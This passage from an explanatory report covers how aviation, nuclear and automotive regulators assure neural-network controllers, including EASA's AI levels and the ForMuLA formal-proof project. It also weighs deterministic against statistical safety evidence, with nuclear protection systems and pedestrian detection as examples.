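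The levels in the title describe the role of the AI. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person as a team, and at Level 3 it acts much more independently. The concept paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only networks that learn from data sets before deployment. A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning is therefore outside its scope, and if it flew without close supervision, its level would also exclude it.

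EASA and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal proofs in the ForMuLA project, which reported in 2023. Their example was a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They used formal methods to check whether small disturbances in the measurements could change the estimate too much. They also checked *monotonicity*, which here means that signs of faster wear should never make the network predict a longer life.

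These are input-output properties like those in the second section. They suit this task because a prediction of remaining life that rises as the bearing degrades is wrong, whatever the correct value is. The project is good evidence that proofs can contribute to learning assurance. It is much weaker evidence about controllers, because an estimate of a bearing's life, unlike a controller's output, does not immediately change the next measurement.

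In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for turning this work into detailed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI. The consultation ran until February 2026. The proposal again concentrates on networks that learn from data sets and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It has no legal force until EASA adopts it, and further proposals are needed to apply it to particular parts of aviation.

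Industry has been preparing a joint standard through EUROCAE in Europe, where it is numbered ED-324, and SAE International in the United States, where it is ARP6983. It is meant to give manufacturers a detailed development process for satisfying regulators, starting with networks trained on labelled data before deployment. The standard was still a draft when EASA opened its consultation in November 2025. A developer of a reinforcement-learning controller therefore cannot follow an established standard and would have to negotiate with the regulator what evidence to provide.

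### Should the evidence be deterministic or statistical?

Regulators and their advisers agree that more serious consequences require stronger evidence, but they disagree about what that evidence should be for neural-network controllers.

The argument for deterministic evidence starts with the limits of testing. The three nuclear regulators believe that tests alone cannot give significant assurance about the safety of most AI systems. They want the simplest suitable technology, so that engineers can understand how it fails and few types of failure remain unknown. Where failure would have the most severe consequences, they say new design and analysis techniques may one day verify that AI is reliable enough, but those techniques would first have to be shown to work. Aviation treats software on a similar basis.

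Supporters of statistical evidence first argue that it is hard to specify what should be proved. Adelard accepts that a frozen network's failures are systematic, because the same input gives the same output. But it argues that engineers usually cannot work out which inputs cause failures, so treating the failures as random is more useful in practice. ISO 21448 relies on statistical evidence for unknown scenarios because no one can list every situation that could arise on an open road. On this view, requiring deterministic evidence for everything would exclude systems that could be safer than the people or equipment they replace.

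Statistical evidence is weak at the highest safety levels. A sample of 29 weld defects can support a 90% detection rate, but no practical number of flights can support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Deterministic evidence covers only the situations engineers have described. An operator who has both kinds of evidence still needs some reason to think that an undescribed situation will not make the whole system fail.

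In a nuclear plant, the protection system can often provide that reason. It monitors a few physical quantities, such as pressure, temperature and neutron levels, and responds by shutting the reactor down, which is simple and nearly always appropriate. Engineers can demand deterministic evidence for this system and accept weaker, statistical evidence for the network it guards. However, shutdown does not end every accident, because the fuel still needs cooling afterwards, as it did at Three Mile Island.

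Cars have no equally simple protection. A conventional monitor can check the distance to an object, but recognising that the object is a pedestrian about to step into the road usually takes another neural network. The right response also varies, because hard braking prevents some crashes and causes others. Automotive engineers therefore cannot base the whole safety claim on a small conventional system, as nuclear engineers try to do. They have to rely on statistical evidence for functions where a failure can kill, so the distance driven and the choice of routes matter much more than in the nuclear sector.
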